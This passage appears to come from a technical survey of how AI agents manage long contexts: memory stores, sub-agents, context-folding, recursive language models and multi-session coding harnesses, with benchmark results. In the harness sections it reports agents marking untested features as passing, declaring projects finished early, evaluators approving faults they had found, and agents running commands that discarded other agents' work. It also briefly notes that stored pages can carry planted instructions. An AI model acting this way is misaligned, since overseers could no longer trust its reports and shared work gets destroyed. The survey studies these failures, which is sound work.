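the probability that the world is in state s at step t, given the history h. An agent that knew these probabilities exactly would need nothing else from its history to choose its next action. No model can calculate them for a real software project, so PoS has the model list the relevant objects, their conditions and how they are related, with a source and a confidence level for each claim. The checker tests each change to the list against the evidence as well as for contradictions.

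This checking was essential on *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark that lets researchers vary how much text an agent must handle. Across three models, PoS succeeded 5 to 13 percentage points more often than an agent with its raw history. Without the checks, PoS ranged from 1 point better than that agent to 2 points worse. An explicit description of the world is therefore not enough, perhaps because a mistaken entry looks just like a correct one, so the agent relies on it when planning.

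The checks take a lot of computation. On a set of 103 software failures to diagnose, PoS raised one model's accuracy from 24.3% to 38.8% but used five times as many tokens. The agent with the raw history didn't get a similar budget for checking its own conclusions, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the form of the memory.

### How rewriting shrinks a store

Distilled lessons can deteriorate as the agent updates them. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which the model rewrites its whole store of lessons at every update. They ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the store held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model shortened the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7%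 the agent scored without any store.

The researchers call this context collapse. The model would have had to reproduce 18,000 tokens to keep everything, and models tend to condense long texts when they rewrite them. The researchers' system, ACE, keeps the store as a list of separate entries, each with a label and a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. After a task, the model proposes a few new entries, and ordinary code adds them to the list and removes duplicates, so the model never has to write out the whole store. The researchers report average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks over other methods.

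Later tests were less favourable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, compared ACE with simply giving the model records of past runs. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the success rates were:

| Model | No memory | ACE's lessons | Records of past runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 60% | 81% |
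| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 73% | 92% |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE had the best result of any method on AppWorld, but with three other models it did no better than having no memory. *Use and Disuse* also found no clear advantage for ACE's approach. In its ALFWorld tests, agents using ACE's method in Hippocam still completed nearly every task but took 9.0 actions on average, compared with 8.1 when they used stored facts and lessons directly. ACE may well prevent sudden collapse, but these results give little reason to prefer its distilled lessons to the records behind them.

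To find out what makes lessons deteriorate, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same sequence of puzzles, with correct solutions, and changed only how it could update its memory:

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but didn't edit them | 64.0% |
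| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the solved puzzles and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but forbidding it recovered only 7 of the 33 points between the first row and the last. Hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones recovered another 20. A mistaken lesson therefore seems to lead the model to write others, much as a model's past errors lowered its accuracy in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. A single bad entry can also make an agent fail more often. In a shopping test, the agent succeeded more often after the researchers deleted one entry that had led it to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying something.

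### Memory over hundreds of tasks

These puzzles belong to ARC-AGI Stream, a benchmark that follows an agent's memory over a long series of tasks. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern being transformed, and the agent has to work out the rule. In one experiment, a coding agent had full control over its memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
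|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped every model at first, but by the end only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with it than without it. Some drop from the best score is inevitable because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, but comparing scores with and without memory avoids this problem. Context rot is an unlikely explanation for the decline, since padding the context to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

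In the paper's most striking result, GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 54% on 19 puzzles after repeatedly updating its memory with their correct solutions. The researchers had chosen these puzzles because the model had solved them all without memory, so some of the decline may be bad luck on later attempts. They also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles ten times, which gives a fairer measure of the damage. Average accuracy was still much lower after ten rounds of updates (38.5%) than without memory (58.5%).

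ARC-AGI Stream doesn't test whether an agent remembers what a user said three weeks ago or can pick up an unfinished project. Its puzzles are independent, so a record of one solution never goes out of date. In a real project, a note such as "all tests pass" can go out of date and have to be overwritten, but the agent can check it by running the tests again. It can't easily check a general lesson once it has discarded the cases behind it. An agent would therefore do well to update its description of the present freely, keep its records unchanged, and treat any lesson as provisional while it can still consult the supporting records. It should also treat the records with some suspicion, because a saved web page or email may contain planted instructions that persist into later sessions.

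## Dividing a task among separate contexts

An agent can also keep its context small by giving sub-agents the parts of a task that take a lot of reading but have short answers. Each sub-agent reads in its own context and returns only its answer.

Suppose a lead agent has to compare the safety records of five airlines. It starts one sub-agent per airline, and each reads 100,000 tokens of accident reports and returns 1,500 tokens of findings. The lead agent reads 7,500 tokens instead of 500,000.

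The sub-agents still read 500,000 tokens between them, but they process much less repeated text. If every step adds 2,500 tokens, a single agent needs 200 steps and processes about 50 million tokens of input, because the harness resends the growing history at every step. Each sub-agent needs only 40 steps and processes about 2 million tokens, or about 10 million for all five.

The drawback is that the lead agent receives only what the sub-agents report. If two of the airlines have merged and neither sub-agent mentions it, the lead agent may count the same accidents twice. Still, a sub-agent is given the question its report should answer, whereas a model that summarises during compaction has to predict what later steps will need.

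### A lead agent with sub-agents

In the most common arrangement, delegation works like any other tool call:

1. The lead agent calls a tool that creates a sub-agent, and writes instructions for it.
2. The harness starts a new context with those instructions and a set of tools. The lead agent's history is usually not included.
3. The sub-agent runs its own loop until it has an answer.
4. The harness adds the answer to the lead agent's context as a tool result and leaves out everything else the sub-agent read or wrote.

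*SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a system in which the lead agent creates sub-agents during the run, gives them different roles, models and tools, and runs several at once. Moonshot AI reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls for its Kimi K2.5 model, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

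The lead agent may do little of the work itself. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a swarm built on GPT-5 wrote about 320,000 tokens per question on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search problems. The lead agent wrote 6.6% of those tokens, and sub-agents that only reviewed other agents' work wrote about a quarter.

### Context-Folding

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect with one agent that works on one thing at a time. When the agent reaches a part of the task that needs a lot of reading, it calls a "branch" tool and describes the sub-task. It works on the sub-task with its earlier history, including the user's original message, still in the context. When it has finished, it calls a "return" tool with a short report. The harness then removes everything the agent did inside the branch and keeps the report. In one search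 run with four branches, this reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

The researchers tested this with Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, on SWE-bench Verified and on 150 search questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. The folding and summarising agents had a window of about 32,000 tokens, which they could fill up to ten times. The agent that kept its full history had a window of 327,000 tokens.

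| Method | Search, untrained | Search, trained | Coding, untrained | Coding, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full history | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summarise when the window is full | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Fold, with ordinary training | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Fold, with extra rewards and penalties | | 62.0% | | 58.0% |

Before training, folding was slightly better than summarising but clearly worse than keeping everything. The agent tended to do its heavy reading outside the branches, or to stay in a branch after finishing the sub-task. The researchers therefore added penalties for filling the main context and for straying from the sub-task. With these penalties, the main context in search runs shrank to about 8,000 tokens.

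The trained folding agent's lead over the agent with the full history is less certain than its lead over summarising. On coding, it scored 58.0% against 57.4%, a difference of three problems out of 500. On search, it got twelve more questions right out of 150, but it also made nearly twice as many tool calls. Still, matching an agent with a window ten times larger is useful in itself. Folding also held up better when the researchers combined up to 50 questions into one task, even though the agent with the full history had a million-token window for this test.

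*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) discusses a complication in training agents to fold. As the agent learns to write different summaries, it changes what it will see at later steps, so the inputs it learns from keep changing.

### Recursive Language Models

With sub-agents and folding, somebody still has to read the material into a context before shortening it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the input out of the main model's context from the start. Their method, RLM for short, works as follows:

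1. The harness stores the whole input as a variable in a Python programming environment. The model receives only basic information about it, such as its length and a short sample from the beginning.
2. The model writes code to inspect the input, for example by searching for a word or printing the first page.
3. The code can also call a language model on pieces of the input. A short loop can cut the input into a thousand pieces and ask the same question about each.
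4. The answers go into other variables. The model sees only what its code prints, and the harness cuts off long printouts. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), which also tests RLMs, sets the limit at 20,000 characters.
5. The model combines the stored results with more code or more calls, and returns the final answer from a variable.

In ordinary delegation, a lead agent usually has to write out every assignment, which limits how many it can give. An RLM can instead use a loop to make thousands of calls with a few lines of code, and it can return an answer longer than the model could write in one response.

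Zhang and colleagues tested this mainly with GPT-5, and used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls that processed individual pieces. The scores below come from three benchmarks. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model must answer questions about 1,000 documents supplied together. In OOLONG, it must classify nearly every line of a list and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all pairs of users in such a list who meet certain conditions.

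| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that compacts as it reads | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM that can write code but not call a model | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
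| RLM with three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For search questions, keeping the input in a file or variable was enough. The RLM that couldn't call a model scored 88.0, and OpenCode beat every RLM. Calling a model on pieces of the input mattered more when the task required understanding almost every line. Without those calls, the RLM scored below plain GPT-5 on OOLONG, because code alone can do little more than match keywords.

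The method also depends on a model that writes good code. Qwen3-Coder scored only 23.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with one level of calls and did no better with more levels, partly because of its syntax errors. It also started thousands of calls for simple tasks until the researchers warned it not to. Costs are unpredictable even with GPT-5. The typical RLM run cost less than giving GPT-5 the input directly, but a few very expensive runs made the average cost higher.

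### Why a short summary can't answer a question about all pairs

Suppose an agent reads a list of orders and has to find every pair of customers who bought the same product. The first three lines are:

- Ana bought a lamp.
- Ben bought a desk.
- Cara bought a rug.

Suppose an agent is reading a list of purchases to find pairs of customers who bought the same product. When its window fills, it writes a summary: "Three customers bought household goods, and no two bought the same thing." It then reads that Dev bought a desk. Ben, one of the first three customers, also bought a desk, but the agent can't match them because the summary left out his purchase. Any customer might match someone further down, so the summary would have to keep every name and product, which is the whole list.

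The input for OOLONG-Pairs questions is a little easier to summarise. One task is to list every pair of users in which both have asked at least one question whose answer is a number or a place. A summary could keep just the users who qualify, but the model would have to classify every line correctly, and the list would still grow with the input. An RLM can classify the lines in separate calls, store the results and form the pairs with code.

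The compaction agent scored 0.1, the same as GPT-5 with the whole input in its context. The 32,000-token inputs fit easily into GPT-5's 272,000-token window, so the agent probably never had to compact. The low score is better evidence that GPT-5 couldn't classify every line and write out all the pairs in one go than that summaries fail on such questions. Newer models may do better without help.

### The dispute between Anthropic and Cognition

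Anthropic made the best-known case for sub-agents in June 2025, when it described its research product in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the research and sends several sub-agents to search at the same time. According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a system with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tests, a relative gain equivalent to a rise from 40% to 76%, for example. The software developer Willison (2025) had doubted that such systems were worth the trouble, but wrote that Anthropic's account had changed his mind.

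The system also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. The sub-agents may therefore have helped mainly by letting the system use more tokens. Testing this would require giving a single agent the same number of tokens and a way to keep its context from overflowing.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took the opposite view that month in an essay by Walden Yan called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan argued that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents with separate contexts make conflicting ones. For example, if two sub-agents build parts of a simple video game, one may draw a background in a style that doesn't suit the character the other has made, even though each part is fine by itself. Yan recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with summaries if the history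 gets too long.

Later systems have run into this problem. In an early version of the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), sub-agents had the same tools as the main agent. They got confused about their roles and clashed with the main agent when both updated the to-do list. The developers then reserved the list for the main agent and limited the sub-agent that explores the code to read-only tools. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a related weakness in systems where one agent hands over to another, since what the first has worked out doesn't automatically reach the second.

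For some tasks, however, separate contexts help because agents can't see each other's work. *SwarmResearch* (2026) uses many coding agents to look for better solutions to open-ended problems. When all the agents can see that one has found a stronger solution, they abandon their own ideas and switch to that solution. The system therefore starts its exploring agents with fresh contexts, and only the lead agent sees a summary of every attempt.

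Anthropic and Cognition were also mostly discussing different kinds of work, since Anthropic's system searches for information and Cognition's agent writes software. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* says that multi-agent systems suit research with parallel strands and are less effective for tightly interdependent tasks such as coding, which is close to Cognition's point. In 2026, Anthropic followed its first article with a guide on when to use multi-agent systems and how to build them.

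### Sub-agents compared with discarding history

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report on its model, compares a swarm with a simpler way of managing context. Moonshot trained the lead agent by reinforcement learning while keeping the sub-agents fixed. The reward was

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The first term rewards creating sub-agents, because otherwise the lead agent tended to do everything itself. The second rewards finishing sub-tasks, to discourage the lead agent from creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The last rewards a good result. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the result counted by the end of training.

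On BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent without context management, 74.9% as a single agent that discarded its history when the context overflowed, and 78.4% as a swarm. The report presents the 17.8-point difference between the first and last scores as a gain from using many agents, but a single agent achieved most of that gain by discarding its history, and the swarm added only 3.5 points. Moonshot didn't report a score for summarising the history instead, which might have narrowed the gap further.

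The swarm had a clearer advantage in speed. On WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting many separate facts, it reached the same accuracy three to four and a half times faster than a single agent, and its final score was 79.0% against 72.7%. Moonshot also says the swarm is more efficient on BrowseComp, but it measures this in critical steps, which count only the longest-running sub-agent at each stage. A swarm can therefore finish quickly and still use far more computation. For example, if the lead agent takes one step to start five sub-agents and each takes 40 steps, the stage has 41 critical steps but 201 steps in total.

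None of these tests resembles a coding run that lasts for hours. Salle and colleagues, who studied compaction in such runs, left the comparison with sub-agents to future work.

### Which tasks divide well

A task divides well if each part has a short answer and can be done without knowing how the others are going. Looking up the same facts about fifty companies is an ideal case, and so is finding every file that uses a certain function. Writing the code that depends on those files is much harder to divide, so for software it is sensible to have many agents read and one write. A separate agent is also useful for reviewing finished work, and some harnesses for long projects use one as an evaluator.

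A lead agent can still separate parts that depend on each other if it can state exactly what one needs from another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made up of linked sub-problems. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them, and an RLM built on it solved 50.6%. Success on chess problems rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but success on mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%.

The researchers then told the RLM to list the sub-problems and what each depended on, solve each in a separate call, check the answer, and copy it word for word into any later call that needed it. Its overall success rate rose to 65.6%, and its success rate in mathematics recovered to 32.0%. When GPT-5.2 had to follow similar instructions in a single context, its success rate fell to 28.6%. In these problems, one part needs only a number or a short answer from another, but two halves of a computer program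 may depend on each other in dozens of ways, and a lead agent may not notice some of them until the halves fail to fit together.

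## Harnesses that carry a project across many sessions

Some projects are too long for one context, even with compaction, so the harness runs them as a series of sessions. Each session starts with a fresh context containing only its instructions and has access to what earlier sessions left on disk. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering article from November 2025, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and have no memory of the previous shift.

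Newer models get further in one session, but long projects still need handoffs. In July 2026, the software blog slhck.info (2026) reported that coding agents now keep going far longer than its author would have expected a year earlier, but that the author still couldn't give an entire project to one session and come back later.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Anthropic asked agents to build a copy of its chat website, claude.ai, from a short request. Even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, failed to build a production-quality application. Often the agent tried to build everything at once, ran out of context partway through, and left a half-finished feature with no documentation. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session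 sometimes saw that a lot was finished and declared the job done. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end, according to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a set of notes on the article.

The remedy begins with a special first session, which prepares the project for the others. It creates:

- a feature list, which expands the user's request into requirements that an agent can test. The claude.ai copy had more than 200, all marked as failing at first. One entry says that the "New chat" button creates a fresh conversation, gives five steps for checking this, and ends with a field called "passes", set to false.
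- a progress file, in which each session records what it did.
- a start script, which sets up and launches the application.
- a version-control repository, which stores successive states of the code with a short message about each.

Every later session then follows the same routine:

1. The agent reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent history of the code.
2. It runs the start script and checks that the application works.
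3. It chooses one failing feature and builds it.
4. It tests the feature in the running application, as a user would.
5. If the feature works, the agent marks it as passing, saves the code to the repository and updates the progress file.

Working on one feature at a time addresses the first failure, because a single feature is likely to fit in one context. The feature list addresses the second, because an agent that finds 140 entries still marked as failing has little reason to conclude that the project is finished. The testing step addresses the third. Anthropic gave the agent extra tools for testing, which helped it find bugs that weren't obvious from the code.

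Anthropic's engineers stored the feature list as JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it, according to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). The routine is slow. A demonstration on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, uses 200 features and sessions of 5 to 15 minutes, so at one feature per session the whole application would take between 17 and 50 hours.

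*Memory tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its notes feature, now recommends the same pattern. The tool automatically adds an instruction for the agent to read its notes before doing anything else and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment. This reduces the risk that an agent has good notes but never opens them.

The pattern has two weak points. The first is the feature list, which the agent writes from a short request in the first session. If it misreads the request, every later session inherits the mistake. The list also describes what to build, so a restriction such as leaving the billing folder alone needs to be recorded separately. The second is that the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. If it wrongly passes 5% of 200 features, ten broken ones will be marked as finished, and later sessions will have no reason to check them again.

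### A planner, a builder and a separate evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a more elaborate harness in which a separate agent does the testing. A planner first turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It avoids technical detail because a wrong decision there would affect everything built on it. A generator then builds the application in "sprints" of one feature each. After each sprint, an evaluator tests the result by clicking through the running application and checking the contents of its database.

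Before each sprint, the builder proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". One contract, for a level editor in a game-making program, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the builder receives a detailed list of faults.

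Anthropic introduced the evaluator because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This may be partly because the builder's context is full of arguments for its own choices, which makes a favourable verdict more likely. A builder that has misunderstood a requirement is also likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding. The evaluator's fresh context leaves out the builder's arguments, but the evaluator is still a similar model with many of the same blind spots.

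Separating the two agents wasn't enough on its own. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, concluded that they didn't matter, and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Anthropic's engineer read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. But he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a similar division in a system that investigates security alerts, where a "Critic" agent reviews the other agents' findings.

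An evaluator can also help when no test gives a yes-or-no answer. In an earlier experiment on web design, Anthropic's evaluator scored pages for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and the builder revised its page 5 to 15 times over up to four hours. Scores generally rose before levelling off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one. The wording of the criteria also influenced the designs, and the pages began to look alike after the engineer wrote that the best designs were "museum quality".

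The engineer tested the full harness by asking it for a program for making retro video games, and gave a single agent the same request. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the player's input. The harness's planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the resulting games were playable, though they had rough physics and a wall the player couldn't get past. The harness's run took six hours, according to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*, and cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

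The comparison covers one run of each setup on a single request, so luck may account for some of the difference. The harness also had a much bigger budget and a more ambitious specification. A fairer test would give the single agent the same specification and budget, perhaps spread over repeated attempts. The more expensive setup produced a better program, but this comparison doesn't show which part of the setup was responsible.

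### Context anxiety

When Anthropic designed its first multi-session harness, it was also dealing with Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up work too early as the model approached what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety", a term that refers only to the behaviour.

With compaction, the same agent carried on with a shortened history and could still hurry to finish. Anthropic therefore used context resets, in which the harness discards the whole context and starts a new agent with a structured handoff that describes the state of the work and the next steps. The resets worked, but they made runs slower, more complicated and more expensive, and the new agent depended entirely on the quality of the handoff.

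The behaviour had almost disappeared with Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed the resets, which *Scaling Managed Agents* says had become "dead weight", and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

The November finding was that Opus 4.5 with compaction fell short, but in the March harness the model also had a specification, sprints and an evaluator. So for this model, dividing up the work and checking it probably mattered more than starting afresh.

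### Parts that go out of date

Context resets illustrate a general problem with harnesses. Each part reflects an assumption that the model can't do something by itself, and that assumption may be false for the next model. An outdated part still adds time and expense, and may hinder the model.

It is hard to tell which parts of a harness have become unnecessary. Anthropic's engineer first tried to simplify the March harness by cutting it back radically, but he couldn't reproduce its earlier performance. He then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, he dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. He kept the planner because without it the builder started work immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

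He tested the simpler harness by asking it to build a music production program that runs in a web browser. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124, and the builder worked for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The builder fixed some of these faults, and the finished program could produce a short piece of music, though it was far from professional quality. The evaluator was also of limited use for judging the music, since the model can't hear.

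Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is slightly beyond what the model can do reliably alone, but not when the task is easier. Better models can reliably do more alone, so developers have to test whether the evaluator is still worth its cost with each new model.

Newer models differ in which parts of a harness they make unnecessary. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models two tools for shortening their own context and one paragraph of guidance on when to use them. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted three or four times per session, at the end of a task, and cut its costs with little effect on its scores. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never compacted. Only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol fairly consistently got better results for their cost when they managed their own context. Li and colleagues had suggested that frontier models might compact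 at the right times without a list of conditions, and this seems true of some of them.

Some parts of a harness would be useful even with a perfect model. The model would still need the log to resume after a crash, and a user might want a history of changes however good the code was. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps the log and the way of calling tools fixed, but developers can replace the part that chooses the context. A harness can fetch any stretch of the log, such as the events just before a particular action, and put it back in the context.

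### A C compiler built by 16 agents

In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described one of the largest projects that agents had built up to then. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch. The compiler translates C programs into instructions that a processor can run, and it can build version 6.9 of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computation, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The work took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026).

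On average, a session cost about $10 and yielded about 50 lines of finished code. No session could have held the whole compiler and its history in context, so the agents had to coordinate through the shared code.

Carlini didn't actively intervene while the agents worked, but he had designed their tests, environment and feedback. *Link* (2026), a blog post that quotes his account, says the compiler also compiles the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, but has limitations he couldn't fix, including the lack of a 16-bit x86 compiler. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

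### Translating Bun into another language

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many kinds of memory error before a program runs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did this with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

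Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and the model recorded the results in a guide for the other agents. Another set of agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory and recorded this in a second document. Sumner read both documents, then tried the process on three source files before starting on the rest.

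The full run went wrong after two minutes because the agents were sharing one copy of the code, and some used version-control commands that set aside or discarded the others' unsaved changes. Sumner had the model rewrite the agents' instructions to forbid these commands. To speed up the work, he later divided it among four copies of the code, each with 16 agents.

When an agent wrote code, at least two others reviewed it. Each reviewer saw only the proposed change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled without errors and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that it released a piece of memory immediately after passing it to a library that still needed it. The library would then have used the invalid memory and released it a second time.

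None of the translated code worked at first. Further loops of agents fixed the errors the compiler reported, got individual commands running, and worked through Bun's tests, which contain about a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being translated. The main work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computation, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, and the new version fixed 128 bugs. Willison later found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, which suggests that Anthropic has put the new version into everyday use.

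For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents, read their output for problems, and had the model change the loops when something went wrong. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year to do the same translation. That may be right, but no team attempted it.

### What these accounts leave open

Both projects had unusually good ways to check the work. C is precisely specified and has large test suites, while Bun's agents had the original program as a reference and a million checks to pass. Agents might do much worse on a project whose requirements are vague or change.

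Companies are also more likely to publish their successes, so we can't tell from these accounts how often similar projects fail. Nor can we tell which parts of the harness were necessary. For Bun, one reviewer per change might have been enough, or the tests might have caught most of the same errors without any reviewers. Finding out would require running the same project several times with the same model and budget, while changing one part of the harness. Nobody has done this, probably because each run would cost $165,000.

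### How much the harness changes scores

Researchers have made controlled comparisons on smaller tasks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks:

| Harness | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
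| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in success between harnesses was 8 percentage points, or four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different totals, with up to two fewer solved tasks for a given model and harness.

Vats and Golev emphasise that OpenCode's token count is about 40 times Goose's. This ratio is doubtful because Goose's count probably leaves out most of the input that is repeated at every turn. Goose's totals work out to about 14,000 tokens per task over 18 to 25 turns, or between 550 and 750 per turn. The instructions, tool descriptions and history sent at every turn would normally take up far more than that. OpenCode's totals work out to about 26,000 per turn, which is much more plausible. The researchers acknowledge that Goose reports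 only a single total, but still consider the ratio sound. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is safer because the researchers counted their tokens in the same way. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands-SDK with one model and 1.8 times as many with the other, for the same success rate.

The harnesses also failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK has explicit steps for verifying work, but it was the only one with failures in which the agent had accepted a plausible but wrong solution, and it had 14 of them. This fits Anthropic's experience that agents judge their own work poorly, though the sample is small and the researchers labeled the failures by a fixed rule after the runs.

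Each run could last only 15 minutes, so the study can't show what a feature list or a handoff adds to a project that takes days. Busch and colleagues used longer sessions, in which a user gives the agent a series of programming tasks in one chat over 35 to 212 turns. They ran Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in several harnesses, including their own, CTXAgent. Each model's success was again very similar across harnesses, except that on the hardest sessions GPT-6.1 Sol did about 25% better in OpenCode and CTXAgent than in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness.

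Costs varied more, and the cheapest harness depended on the model. On sessions of mixed difficulty with Opus 5.5, CTXAgent cost 34% less than Claude Code at its cheapest setting. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it cost 16% more than Codex, mainly because the model wrote very long summaries. In the longest session, using the same model, CTXAgent cost $26.29 and Codex cost $12.14. These results are rough because they come from three sessions of each kind and one very long one. The researchers were also testing their own harness.

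The harness can affect success more consistently on other tasks. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can program the rules of video games, compared several harnesses and found that every model tested solved the most tasks in Claude Code, while Codex took the fewest turns. Claude Code was also the most expensive harness for running Qwen-3.8-Max.

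## Whether a larger window makes an agent more reliable

A larger context window lets a model see more of its own history, but it also leaves more room for context rot. To see which effect is stronger, we would run the same model with the same tools, files, harness and time limit, and change only how large the context can grow before the harness compacts it. Both agents work under the same conditions until the smaller window first fills, so any difference before then is due to chance. We can therefore learn only about runs that outgrow the smaller window.

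### The same model with two windows

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, includes such a test. Its 134 tasks range from software engineering to mathematical proofs, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. An agent can test its work locally and submit it to a judge that runs hidden tests and returns scores or comments. The researchers track the best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 100.

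Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code on 42 of the tasks with a 200,000-token window and with a million-token window. The agent with the larger window was ahead at every checkpoint, by 5.8 points after 2 hours and by 4.4 after 12.

The effect is fairly large by the benchmark's standards. On all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.3 after 12 hours with the million-token window, and GPT-5.5 scored 48.4 with a window of 256,000 tokens. If Opus 4.8 lost 4.4 points on the full set with a smaller window, it would fall behind GPT-5.5 with a score of 46.9. With the larger window, it reached that score after about five hours.

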